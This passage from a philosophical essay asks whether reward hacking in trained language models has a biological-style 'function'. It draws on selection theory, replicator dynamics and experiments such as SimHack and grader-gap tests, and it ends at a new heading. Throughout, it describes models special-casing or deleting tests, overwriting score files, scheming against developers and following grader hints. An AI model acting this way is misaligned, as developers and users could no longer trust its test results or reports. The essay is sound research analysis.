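Artiga's main example of learning that does count as selection is operant conditioning, in which a behaviour becomes more frequent because a reward follows it. In the example, a rat called Eric is in a box where pressing a lever while a light is on produces food. He first presses it by accident, and after several rewards he presses it whenever the light comes on. The relevant rule that rats evolved is roughly "do whatever gets reinforced", rather than any rule about levers. Artiga argues that "do whatever gets reinforced" is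 another way of saying "acquire a new function".

The philosopher Carolyn Price objects that such a view leaves no room for learning the wrong thing. Natasha the mouse falls ill after eating blackberries contaminated by acid rain, and then avoids blackberries, although they are the most nutritious food available to her. Another mouse falls ill after eating a poisonous plant and learns to avoid that. The learning took the same course in both mice, so it can't be what makes Natasha's aversion a mistake. Artiga replies that natural selection gave the learning mechanism functions of its own, and that Natasha's aversion is a mistake because it doesn't protect her from poison. Similarly, a behaviour learned through operant conditioning can have a new function even when the mechanism that produced it fails in its own wider function of raising the animal's fitness.

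This suggests that reward hacking may be a failure of the training process even if the learned behaviour is working properly. The disposition to special-case tests could have the function of raising measured reward. Butlin notes that forms of learning get functions from natural selection or from the people who design them, so the training that produced this disposition could still have failed to do what its designers set it up to do.

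Reinforcement learning also gives a better answer to the question of what the population is. The candidates are kinds of behaviour, and each one's share of the population is the probability that the model produces it. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the "population-policy equivalence". A model that writes general solutions in 60 percent of its attempts corresponds to a population in which 60 percent of the members always do so.

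In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model in which this kind of selection is easy to see. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions, each labelled A or B, as one of two characters. "Alice" answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, and "Bob" did the reverse. The model began its answers with each name about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to A questions only and rewarded correct answers, whichever name the model gave.

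The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40 to 63 percent, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 40 percent to zero. Since the two sets contained the same questions under different labels, the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them. Reward had made one existing pattern of behaviour more common and another less common. When Barzdukas and colleagues trained the model on B questions instead, it came to answer mostly as Bob.

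This shows that reinforcement learning can work by selecting among existing behaviours, but not that it usually does, because Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately put the two characters there and say that natural failures may look quite different.

### The coding example as a population

Evolutionary game theory has a standard equation for how selection changes the make-up of a population, known as the replicator dynamics. Write *w*ᵢ for the share of the population that shows behaviour *i*, *r*ᵢ for the average reward of that behaviour, and *R* for the average reward across the whole population. Then

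growth rate of *w*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *R*.

Here the growth rate is the change in a share per unit of time, divided by the share's current size. Behaviours that do better than average become more common, and their growth rate depends only on how much better they do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes this equation as the limit of standard learning rules as their steps become very small.

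Suppose the coding model starts with general solutions in 60 percent of attempts, special-casing in 1 percent and giving up in 39 percent. These behaviours earn 0.6, 1.0 and 0, so the average reward is

*R* = 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 1.0 + 0.39 × 0 = 0.37.

The replicator equation gives general solutions a growth rate of 0.6 − 0.37 = +0.23. Special-casing grows at +0.63 and giving up at −0.37.

To see whether training obeys this equation, suppose the model has one adjustable number *η*ᵢ, called a logit, for each behaviour. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities:

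*w*ᵢ = exp(*η*ᵢ) / (sum of exp(*η*ⱼ) over all behaviours *j*).

Raising one logit raises the share of its behaviour and lowers the others. If *η*ᵢ rises slightly, *w*ᵢ changes at the rate *w*ᵢ(1 − *w*ᵢ), and every other share *w*ⱼ changes at the rate −*w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ. Multiplying each of these changes by the reward of its behaviour and adding them up gives the slope of the average reward:

slope for *η*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R*).

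Ordinary gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to this slope. The slopes are 0.60 × 0.23 = 0.138 for general solutions, 0.01 × 0.63 = 0.0063 for special-casing and 0.39 × (−0.37) = −0.1443 for giving up. Because the shares must add up to 1, a behaviour gains ground only if its logit rises faster than the average logit, weighted by the shares. That average is

0.60 × 0.138 + 0.01 × 0.0063 + 0.39 × (−0.1443) ≈ 0.027.

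Subtracting it from each slope gives growth rates of about +0.11, −0.02 and −0.17.

The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, instead of how much the logits change. This cancels the factor *w*ᵢ in the slope, so each logit moves at the rate *r*ᵢ − *R*. The weighted average of those rates is zero, so the probabilities follow the replicator equation exactly. Barzdukas and colleagues point out this connection.

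| Behaviour | Starting share | Reward | Growth rate, natural gradient | Growth rate, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a general solution | 0.60 | 0.6 | +0.23 | +0.11 |
| Special-cases the visible tests | 0.01 | 1.0 | +0.63 | −0.02 |
| Gives up | 0.39 | 0 | −0.37 | −0.17 |

*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a form of the natural gradient that makes the later course of training easy to calculate. Each step multiplies the probability of an action by exp(step size × value of the action), then rescales the probabilities so they add to 1. After time *t*, the ratio of special-casing to general solutions is therefore (1/60) × exp(0.4*t*), where 0.4 is the difference between their rewards. Special-casing catches up when this ratio reaches 1, at *t* = ln 60 / 0.4, or about 10.2.

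Before then, the share of general solutions rises, reaching 88 percent at about *t* = 4.1, mostly because the model stops giving up. The true value of its work rises from 0.36 to 0.53 over the same period. By then the average reward has reached 0.6, so a general solution no longer gets more reward than average. Special-casing then displaces general solutions, and by *t* = 10.2 the true value has fallen to 0.30.

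Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find the same turning point in *Rate or Fate?*, which analyses training with unreliable tests. Their key quantity is the probability that a good solution earns the reward minus the probability that a bad one does. Bad solutions should die out if this difference is positive and take over if it is negative. When they trained a small language model to write Python programs and corrupted the rewards by set amounts, its accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

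In the coding example, we can treat general solutions as good and both giving up and special-casing as bad, and compare average rewards instead of probabilities. At the start, bad attempts earn only 0.025 on average because the model gives up in nearly all of them, so the average reward for good attempts is higher by 0.575. But selection also operates among the bad attempts. As the model stops giving up, special-casing makes up a growing share of them, and the difference falls to zero when general solutions peak. It ends at −0.4, even though the tests haven't changed. Treating the behaviours as a population explains this reversal, which would be hidden if we assumed the tests had a fixed error rate.

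### How rarity weakens the analogy

With the ordinary gradient, the behaviour with the highest reward at first becomes less common. In a numerical solution with the same step size, special-casing falls from 1 percent of attempts to about 0.2 percent at around *t* = 370, and it becomes as common as general solutions only at around *t* = 1,450. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every behaviour with less than the highest reward dies out in this model, so special-casing does eventually take over.

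The delay comes from the extra factor *w*ᵢ. A model that special-cases once in a hundred attempts gives training few occasions to reward special-casing. Rare organisms also have few offspring in total, but well-adapted ones still have more offspring each, so their share grows. Rarity doesn't affect a behaviour's growth rate in the replicator equation either. In ordinary gradient ascent, however, a behaviour's influence on its own growth is proportional to how common it already is. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, found that this can stop a learner from recovering an action that was useless earlier but is now the best. They proposed a small change to the algorithm that removes the factor.

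Language-model training is probably closer to the ordinary gradient than to the replicator equation. Rad and colleagues study GRPO, a common method that generates a group of answers to the same problem and strengthens those that score above the group's average. For two kinds of answer, with shares *p* and 1 − *p*, the replicator equation contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), while their equation for GRPO contains that factor squared. A rare kind of answer therefore spreads much more slowly under GRPO than it would under the replicator equation. Their comparison of GRPO to natural selection is fair about the direction of change but overstates the similarity in speed.

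If fitness means reward, the fittest behaviour can decline for a long time under ordinary gradient ascent, which casts doubt on whether gradient ascent is selection. One reply is to define fitness as the rate at which a behaviour spreads, but then the fittest spreads fastest only by definition. A better reply is that biologists already recognise selection that depends on how common a trait is. Warning colours, for instance, protect an insect better when predators have already met many insects with the same colours. Ordinary gradient ascent could be an extreme case of this.

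A second effect is harder to reconcile with the view that gradient descent is a selection process. When two behaviours have the same reward, the replicator equation leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under the ordinary gradient, if both earn the highest reward available, the ratio keeps shifting towards the more common one. Rad and colleagues find a similar pattern in GRPO, where the kind of correct answer that was most common at the start eventually displaces the others. If a coding model had two equally successful tricks for special-casing tests, training would therefore favour the one it already used more. Reward would explain why special-casing replaced honest attempts, but not why one trick replaced the other.

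Real networks don't have a separate logit for each behaviour. The same weights affect many behaviours on many problems. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) accounts for this by giving each of a model's strategies a "fitness" that depends on the rewards of all the attempts in training, including attempts at other problems, weighted by how strongly each attempt is linked to the strategy. A strategy can therefore spread because of rewards earned by other behaviour.

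### Degrees of selection

There may be no sharp line between selection and other processes. Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* defines a Darwinian population as a collection of things that can evolve by natural selection, and distinguishes paradigm cases from marginal ones. He places the cases in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include how faithfully offspring resemble their parents, how much variation there is, how strongly members compete to reproduce, and how gradually fitness changes as traits change (smoothness).

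In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) uses these spaces to compare AI development with biological evolution. His marginal cases include computer viruses that spread by copying themselves but often don't mutate, and empires that conquer their neighbours without producing anything like offspring. He adds dimensions such as whether variation is random or directed and whether selection is blind or guided by someone's aims. Guided selection still counts as selection under the biologist Richard Lewontin's test, which requires only variation, inheritance, and differences in survival and reproduction that depend on the varying traits. Dog breeding passes that test, so the fact that developers choose the reward doesn't rule out gradient descent as a selection process.

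Reinforcement learning scores well on some of these dimensions. Inheritance is faithful because a small change to the weights leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged. Small steps also make the landscape smooth. Competition is strong, which matters because *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) supports Godfrey-Smith's view that competition over reproduction is a core attribute of the clearest cases. One behaviour can become more probable only if others become less so. More importantly, whether a behaviour becomes more probable depends on how its rivals score. In the coding example, an honest attempt that earns 0.6 becomes more probable while the average is 0.37 and less probable once the average passes 0.6.

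This dependence helps to satisfy Garson's theory, which requires the members of a population to affect one another's chances of lasting. Unlike rocks on a beach, behaviours in reinforcement learning meet this requirement, because the success of one reduces the chances of the rest.

The case for calling gradient descent a selection process is weak on variation and weaker still on reproduction. Rad and colleagues show that, in their model, training can't create a kind of answer whose starting probability is zero, so it can only change the balance among kinds that were already possible. As for reproduction, the training program records the result of an attempt in the weights, and the weights produce later attempts, so one attempt doesn't produce the next as a parent produces a child. The search among finished programs in SpecBench was a plainer case of selection in this respect.

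Supervised learning is further than reinforcement learning from a typical case of selection. The possible answers compete, in the sense that their probabilities must add up to 1, but an answer doesn't become more probable because of any effect it had when the model gave it. Reward hacking is mainly a problem of reinforcement learning, so the argument about function doesn't need supervised learning to count as selection.

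Whether reinforcement learning is close enough to the paradigm depends on the theory of function. Neander's definition rules it out, because a behaviour has no genotype. Shea's and Butlin's accounts include it, and so does Garson's if kinds of behaviour can form a population. Millikan's account includes it only if a repeated behaviour counts as a copy of earlier ones. That seems reasonable for a habit that reward has strengthened, because later attempts resemble earlier ones as a result of what the earlier ones achieved. So the premise is plausible to anyone who already accepts that learning can create functions, but others have little reason to accept it.

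Even then, it applies only to behaviour that training has favoured. Suppose a developer using the ordinary gradient stops the run at *t* = 370. The model still special-cases in about one attempt in 500, and earns full marks each time. Special-casing has lasted better than giving up, but it has lost ground to honest work throughout the run. Training has made the model cheat less often, though an engineer who saw only the finished model might think training had taught it to cheat.

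## What a trained behaviour was selected for

A behaviour that reward has made more common usually has several effects, and only some of them explain its spread. When a model writes code that special-cases the tests, the code passes, the score rises, and the grader (the program or person that gives the score) records a success. A successful honest attempt has all these effects and also solves the problem. The argument that a reward hacker works properly depends on the premise that training selected the hack specifically for raising measured reward.

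### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober drew the distinction behind this premise in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*. He says there is selection *for* a property if having it causes success in survival and reproduction (quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Does teleology hang on in Venice*). Selection *of* a kind of object means only that the process made objects of that kind more common.

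His illustration was a child's toy, which *From Toys to Games* also describes. The toy holds balls of different sizes and colours, and the holes in its platforms get narrower towards the base, so shaking it sends the smallest balls to the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, shaking selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. A small red ball would also have reached the bottom, but a large green one would not.

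Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked this distinction in a 2010 book. In a comment published by Leiter Reports (2010), Sober quotes their claim that natural selection "cannot distinguish between coextensive phenotypic traits", meaning traits found in exactly the same organisms. He replies that there can be selection for one such trait and not for the other. Even if every small ball is green, balls pass through the holes because they are small, not because they are green. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini agree that there is a fact about which trait causes success, but they object that the theory of natural selection can't explain what makes it so.

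That complaint has less force against AI training, because developers can usually inspect and rerun the selection process. Suppose every hack that earned reward also used short variable names. An engineer can lengthen the names, run the tests again and find that the score stays the same. The short names, like the colour in the size example, were therefore not what was selected for.

### The frog problem

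Deciding between two effects is harder when both helped to cause the success. The standard example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In the wild, such things are often flies, which feed the frog. Philosophers want to know what the frog's visual signal represents, and many think the answer depends on whether selection favoured the frog's detector for picking out flies, food, or small dark moving things.

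Fodor supposes that all the flies in the frog's surroundings, and only the flies, are small, dark and moving. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks we could then say the detector's function is to detect flies or to detect small dark moving things, and nothing in its history would favour one description. Yet a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if its detector is for flies, but not if it is for small dark moving things.

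A second difficulty arises even without perfect coincidence. Neander imagines antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. It takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelopes move to higher ground, where they find richer summer pasture, become healthier and have more young. Unlike the colour of the balls, every step in this chain contributed to the selection of the new haemoglobin, so selection seems to have been for all of them.

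The main proposals for settling the frog's case differ over which part of the chain matters:

- Neander looks at what the detector can respond to. The frog's eye and brain can't sense nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured them for sensing it. The signal means that something small, dark and moving is there.
- Millikan looks at what the response needs in order to succeed. Past tongue-flicks helped frogs because there was food in front of them, so the signal means that there is frog food.
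- Nicholas Agar includes all the properties that did causal work, which gives "small, dark, moving frog food".
- Manolo Martínez picks the natural kind that explains why these properties so often occur together. That gives "fly", and Artiga agrees.

Other philosophers accept that there is no single right answer. Daniel Dennett thinks this is harmless, and Karl Bergman compares it to ordinary vagueness, which would explain why experts still disagree.

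Neander has a further rule for causal chains. The frog's visual system responds to both the fly and the light reflected from it, but it was selected for responding to the light because that was a means of responding to the fly, not the other way round. By her rule, the signal is therefore about the fly. Her view still allows for error, since a frog with damage to part of its brain may snap at an experimenter's hand or at its own legs.

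These proposals are mostly about what a signal represents, and the function of a behaviour raises fewer difficulties. We can say both that a frog's tongue is for catching flies and that it is for feeding the frog, because it feeds the frog by catching flies. Choosing between the two descriptions matters only when the tongue does one without the other.

### Passing tests and raising the score

In the coding example, there are four candidates for what special-casing was selected for: solving the task, passing the tests, raising the score and pleasing the grader. Special-casing never solved the task, so training can't have selected it for that. The other three effects form a chain like the one in Neander's antelope example. The program prints the expected answers, the tests pass, the grader reports a high score, and training makes similar attempts more probable. The grader here is only a program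 that runs tests, so pleasing it means getting it to report a pass.

All of these steps helped to cause the reinforcement, so the hack can have the function of passing tests and thereby raising measured reward. In this sense, the third premise is true of any hack that training has reinforced. A rule like Neander's would give priority to raising the score, because passing tests was the means and a higher score was the result. David Papineau has proposed a contrary rule, that a trait's specific function is its most immediate effect, at the lowest level of analysis where the trait still appears as a single component. By that rule the hack is for passing tests, and any later effect on the score belongs to the analysis of a larger system. The argument would need slightly different wording but would still hold, because the hack does pass the tests.

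The two descriptions differ when the model can raise the score without passing any tests, such as by overwriting the file that holds the score. Doing so fulfils the function of raising measured reward but not the function of passing tests. If the model has only ever special-cased tests, its history is consistent with both descriptions. Training would have rewarded overwriting the file if the model had tried it, but a selected-effects function depends on what earlier instances did, not on what would have been rewarded. It therefore seems safer to give the hack the narrower function of passing tests.

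The frog problem also affects when the hack counts as a mistake. Suppose a customer pastes some tests into a request, and the model special-cases them although nobody is computing a reward. On Neander's view, what matters is what the disposition can respond to, which is visible tests. These are present, so the model has responded as it should. On Millikan's view, what matters is what the response needs in order to succeed, which is a grader that rewards matching outputs. There is no such grader, so the model has made a mistake, as a frog does when it snaps at a pellet.

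#### When two effects always coincide

The model that deletes failing tests was trained on hidden tests that it could pass only by solving the problem, so during training, passing the tests always coincided with solving the problem.

"Solving the problem" here can mean using a correct method or giving right answers on untested inputs. Using a correct method helped to cause the high scores. Right answers on untested inputs had no effect on the score, and accompanied success as the balls' colour accompanied their smallness. The selection history therefore distinguishes passing the tests from being right on untested inputs, even though the two always occurred together. The disposition to write general solutions spread because its programs passed tests, not because they would have worked for a customer.

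By this theory, even an honest coding model's good work has the function of passing tests. It doesn't follow that deleting tests performs that function, because deletion is a different behaviour that training had never rewarded before.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which the coincidence later broke down. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Since the reward came from the coin, training selected running right for its effect of reaching the coin. If someone moves the coin, the agent still runs right and misses it, so its behaviour fails to do what training selected it for, whereas special-casing does exactly what training selected it for.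 Designers would be unhappy with both agents, but a selected-effects theory counts only the game-playing agent's behaviour as a failure, and perhaps not as a malfunction, since the conditions have changed.

#### When the effects come apart

Some test suites contain errors, which can lead training to favour one disposition over another. If every test is correct, a disposition to write the correct program and a disposition to write whatever the visible tests accept both earn 1.0, assuming each always succeeds. The ratio between them then stays constant under the replicator equation.

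Now suppose that in 5 percent of the problems every test expects a wrong answer. The correct program earns nothing on those problems, so its average reward is 0.95, while the program that fits the tests still earns 1.0. If fitting the tests starts at 1 percent of attempts and correct programs make up the rest, the ratio after time *t* is

(1/99) × exp(0.05*t*).

Fitting the tests catches up at *t* = ln 99 / 0.05, or about 92. With errors in only 1 percent of the problems, it catches up at about *t* = 460. Even a small divergence is enough for it to catch up, and the change is always towards the rewarded effect.

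The strong version of the selected-effects theory requires a behaviour to have been selected over an alternative. Until a test is wrong, fitting the tests has never earned more reward than correct programming, and its 1 percent share comes from pre-training or chance. Training selects it over an honest alternative only after the effects diverge.

### Whether a language model's functions concern the world

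Sometimes the grader who rates a model's answers is a person, or another model trained to predict people's ratings. Truth and approval then usually go together, as solving a task and passing its tests do when the tests are good. Philosophers have a dispute with the same structure about whether a language model's internal states can be about anything except text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a language model's internal states can be about things in the world. Such a state must carry information about the thing, and a history of learning or selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The information can be indirect. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

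For the condition about history, they distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next piece of text, from its ultimate functions, which are what it achieves by doing that. The proximate function concerns only language. They argue that if raters reward true answers, training gives the model the ultimate function of producing true statements, so a false statement is a failure. More tentatively, they think that pre-training alone can sometimes give a model an ultimate function. Researchers trained Othello-GPT only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board. Keeping track of the board helped it predict legal moves, so training may have given it a function that concerns the game and not just the notation.

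Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training involves genuine selection, and asks what it selects against. A frog goes hungry when its prey detector misfires, whereas a language model gets a lower score when a rater dislikes its answer. The rater compares the answer with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a number. So training favours text that satisfies people who are in contact with the world, which isn't the same as being in contact with it. Cojocariu imagines settlers taking a model to Mars. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, because going outside there is lethal, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air until someone trains it on what the settlers write.

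*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, similarly argues that the internal states of a model with only pre-training represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning (further training for particular behaviour) redirects them towards human beliefs. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) raises the same difficulty. According to the paper, indirect causal links are no special problem, since people rely on them all the time, but it is less clear that training could give a model functions directed at particular things in the world. Williams is more hopeful, and regards it as an open empirical possibility that models trained only on text represent the world.

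The erroneous tests suggest how to judge this dispute. Where raters know the answer, truth helps to cause their approval, so it is part of what training selected for, like each step in the antelopes' chain. Where raters are mistaken, the reward goes to the answer they believe. Training favours approval in both cases, and truth is a means to approval as far as raters can check it. Cojocariu therefore seems right that approval wins when the two conflict, but the claim that functions never reach beyond text looks too strong. A flattering falsehood that raters have repeatedly rewarded can also have the function of winning approval, and perform it well.

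Programming supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument better than conversation does. Test results depend on what a program does when it runs, so a program that reads well but prints the wrong output fails even if everyone believes it is correct. The functions that result from training on such tests therefore concern something outside the text, though only for the inputs tested. In a later commentary, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models whose training links perception, action and success in the physical world. They also suggest that a trained model's internal states may track features that matter for reward but match no human concept. If so, a list of candidates such as "passing tests" and "pleasing the grader" may leave out the best description of what training selected for.

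### Having a function and having a goal

A hack can have the function of raising reward even if nothing in the model aims at reward. Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, imaginary creatures that begin as colour-blind, illustrates this. A mutation gives some of them a pleasant brain state that red things trigger. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers, and so they avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it helps them avoid the snorf. Pietroski holds that the kimu want to see something red and have no thoughts about snorf. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would walk happily towards it.

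Millikan's theory implies that the kimu's brain state represents a place without snorf. Pietroski's description seems more useful for predicting what a kimu will do next, but both sides can agree that the morning climb has the function of avoiding predators. Here "goal" means what guides a creature's behaviour, as red guides the kimu. Butlin uses "goal" for a standard that a training history sets for a whole system, which is closer to a function.

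#### The behavioral selection model

The behavioral selection model, which researchers proposed in December 2025, applies this difference to AI. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from an AI safety organisation, summarises and extends it. The model treats a trained AI's behaviour as the work of many internal patterns, each of which gains or loses influence through the results of the behaviour it produces. A pattern is fit if its behaviour leads to its having influence over the AI that the developer finally deploys. Three families of motive can be as fit as possible:

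- *Fitness-seeking* aims at being selected, or at something that leads directly to it, such as reward.
- *Scheming* aims at something that being selected would make possible later, such as long-term power, and pursues reward as a means to it.
- A *patchwork of proxies*, which Redwood Research calls a kludge, combines narrower aims that together earn high reward. One might be making tests pass in programming, and another might be agreeing with the user in conversation.

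"Motive" here is a way of predicting what the AI will do, and doesn't imply that it has feelings or wishes.

Suppose three coding models each have a different one of these three kinds of motive. Each special-cases the visible tests whenever it can and gets a reward of 1.0. Because reward depends on behaviour, it doesn't distinguish between the motives, and other influences determine which one a model learns. A network may learn a single aim that applies everywhere more easily than a patchwork of aims. Scheming needs an extra step of reasoning, from the distant goal to the present reward, and Redwood Research suggests that a model might gradually lose this step if training never uses it. A real model also may not be as fit as possible, because it may never have tried the hack with the highest reward.

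Special-casing has the same function in all three models, because in each it spread by raising reward. But the models may behave very differently outside training. The patchwork will probably go on special-casing wherever it finds visible tests. A reward-seeker may act as if it were still in training, in case it is. A schemer may act against its developers when it has a chance to gain power, and training would have given that behaviour no function, since no earlier instance of it earned reward. We therefore can't infer much about how dangerous a model is from what training selected its hack for.

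Even "aiming at reward" is ambiguous. Reinforcement learning often strengthens an action according to its return, which adds up the present and later rewards and gives less weight to those further off:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.5. One action brings a reward of 1 now, and another brings nothing now and 1.5 at the next step. The second action gives more total reward, but its return is only 0.75, so training favours the first. It selects that action for its return, not for its total reward. Redwood Research notes that language models usually get one reward at the end of a task, in which case the two quantities coincide. Whether a model aims at one or the other then makes no difference to its training.

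#### Is reward what a model aims at?

AI researcher Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained models will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets reward for picking up litter, training strengthens its tendencies to recognise litter, go towards it and put it away, none of which requires a desire for reward. Turner adds that we shouldn't read a reward function as a statement of how good different outcomes are, because its role is to change the network.

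Turner later defended this view against the apparent counterexample of reward hacking by arguing that the term covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score, for instance by storing the answers to unit tests. In reward optimization, it tries to increase the reward number for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function. Turner counts a model as a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He says that nearly everything researchers have observed is specification gaming.

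He has given up one of his 2022 arguments, that a system in early training couldn't make reward a central aim because it wouldn't know about reward. Language models have already read about reward by the time reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. He now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did then, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

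According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees, holding that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Part of this disagreement may be about whether the target belongs to the training algorithm or to the model it produces. The algorithm can be built to find behaviour that earns high reward, while the model only has habits that used to earn it.

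Højmark and colleagues test whether a model is guided by its graders' preferences or its developer's. They train two copies of the model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a certain coding style and the developer prefers the alternative. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The "grader gap" is the rate at which the first copy uses the style minus the rate at which the second does. If the rates were 80 and 20 percent, the gap would be 60 percentage points in favour of the graders' preference. In versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training, the gap tended to grow over the course of reinforcement learning. In a separate example, a model asked for a random odd number found a stray note that the grader rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

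This is good evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to what it believes a grader wants. It doesn't refute Turner, because the measure by design doesn't distinguish between valuing the grader's approval for its own sake and valuing it as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

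Højmark and colleagues also stress that reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A model may have a narrow habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped without reasoning about reward, while a reward-seeker may behave well because it expects good behaviour to score best. So the third premise doesn't depend on who is right about Turner's claim. If reward strengthens whatever led to it, as he says, that is enough for a hack to have been selected for raising reward.

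### Four origins of a hack

Whether a hack has a function depends on how it arose, which can happen in at least four ways.

| Origin | Example | Had reward favoured this behaviour in this model? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced in training | The model special-cases tests after earning reward for doing so many times | Yes |
| Generalized from a reinforced hack | A model that learned to special-case tests rewrites the script that computes the score | Only a related behaviour |
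| First produced in deployment | A model that always solved its training problems deletes a customer's failing tests | No |
| Copied from the context or another agent | The model finds another agent's table of stored answers and makes one like it | Not necessarily |

The argument that a reward-hacking model is working properly clearly applies only to hacks that training reinforced. Even then, it requires that reward made the hack more common or kept it from disappearing.

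Whether a generalized hack was selected for depends on how broadly we describe the trait. Rewriting the scoring script is new if the trait is special-casing visible tests, but it is another instance if the trait is raising the score by any available means. The broad description makes the argument cover more cases, so it needs support from the model's internal workings. Suppose a single mechanism identifies what will score well and then does it, and training strengthened this mechanism because the resulting behaviour raised the score. The model's goals would then affect its functions, because in Millikan's theory the new hack would have a derived proper function, which it gets from the purpose of the mechanism that produced it. If special-casing was only a narrow habit, the new hack has no such mechanism to give it a function.

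A hack that first appears in deployment has no function of its own, so it neither performs one nor malfunctions. If a model first deletes tests while working for a customer, training didn't select that behaviour, although some more general mechanism may still give the deletion a derived function. If the developer keeps training the model while customers use it, deleting tests could earn reward, become more common and acquire a function of its own.

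When a model copies a hack, its pre-training also matters. Pre-training favours likely continuations of a text, and if the text already contains a hack, another hack may be the likely continuation. The model's disposition to imitate could then be performing its function even though nobody rewarded the hack. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model learns from examples in a prompt, and that this can give it short-lived functions without changing its weights. Cojocariu rejects the idea because everything involved is still text. Either way, imitating an example differs from having one's own attempts rewarded. A model that copies a hack it has just read is more like Artiga's lion cub, which learns to hunt by watching, than like the rat that learns to press a lever.

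Copying between agents may also be a selection process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Millikan allows functions to come from selection among memes, which are pieces of culture that spread by imitation. If agents more often copy the tricks that get past a reviewer, those tricks will spread for that reason, and getting past reviewers could become their function. A trick's function among the agents could differ from anything that training rewarded in the agent now using it.

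## Experiments on how reward hacks arise and spread

To tell whether training gave a hack a function, we need to know whether the hack earned reward before it became common. Outsiders rarely have the training records of commercial models, so the best evidence comes from smaller models that researchers train themselves.

### Hack rates over the course of training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tracked hacks step by step through 325 reinforcement learning runs. They trained two small Qwen3 models on programming problems with a deliberate loophole in the grading. In some runs the model could supply its own tests, and in others it could hard-code the answers to example tests. The researchers classified each of more than 19 million attempts as a correct program, a hack or neither.

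A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing either the full tests or the weaker check that the loophole allowed. A correct program and a successful hack therefore both earned 3.5 points. As in the coding example, hacks could gain an advantage only by succeeding more often than honest attempts.

Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. Some models that initially hacked rarely reached this point sooner than models that initially hacked more often. For the same starting model, the onset also depended on the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each problem and the size of the training steps. This supports a suggestion in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) that hacking results from the dynamics of training as well as from badly specified rewards.

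More attempts per problem could make hacking start earlier, because a rare hack is then more likely to appear. If a model hacks in 1 percent of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 15 percent chance of containing a hack, while a group of 64 has a 47 percent chance. Putting easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when few correct programs compete with the hacks.

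Early in the runs with example tests, many programs passed the examples but were simply wrong, and clear hard-coding was much rarer. Yet hard-coding eventually dominated, presumably because it passes the examples more reliably. An engineer who counted behaviours only at the start would have wrongly predicted which one would dominate.

These runs are the clearest evidence of hacks that training reinforced. Reward on one problem also changed behaviour on others, so the hacks spread partly through generalization. But the researchers planted the loopholes, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones. The results also don't show whether training favoured a narrow habit of hard-coding or a broader tendency to do whatever scores well. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. This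 evidence concerns the models' reasoning and doesn't show how often any particular hack occurs.

### Hacks that begin as imitation

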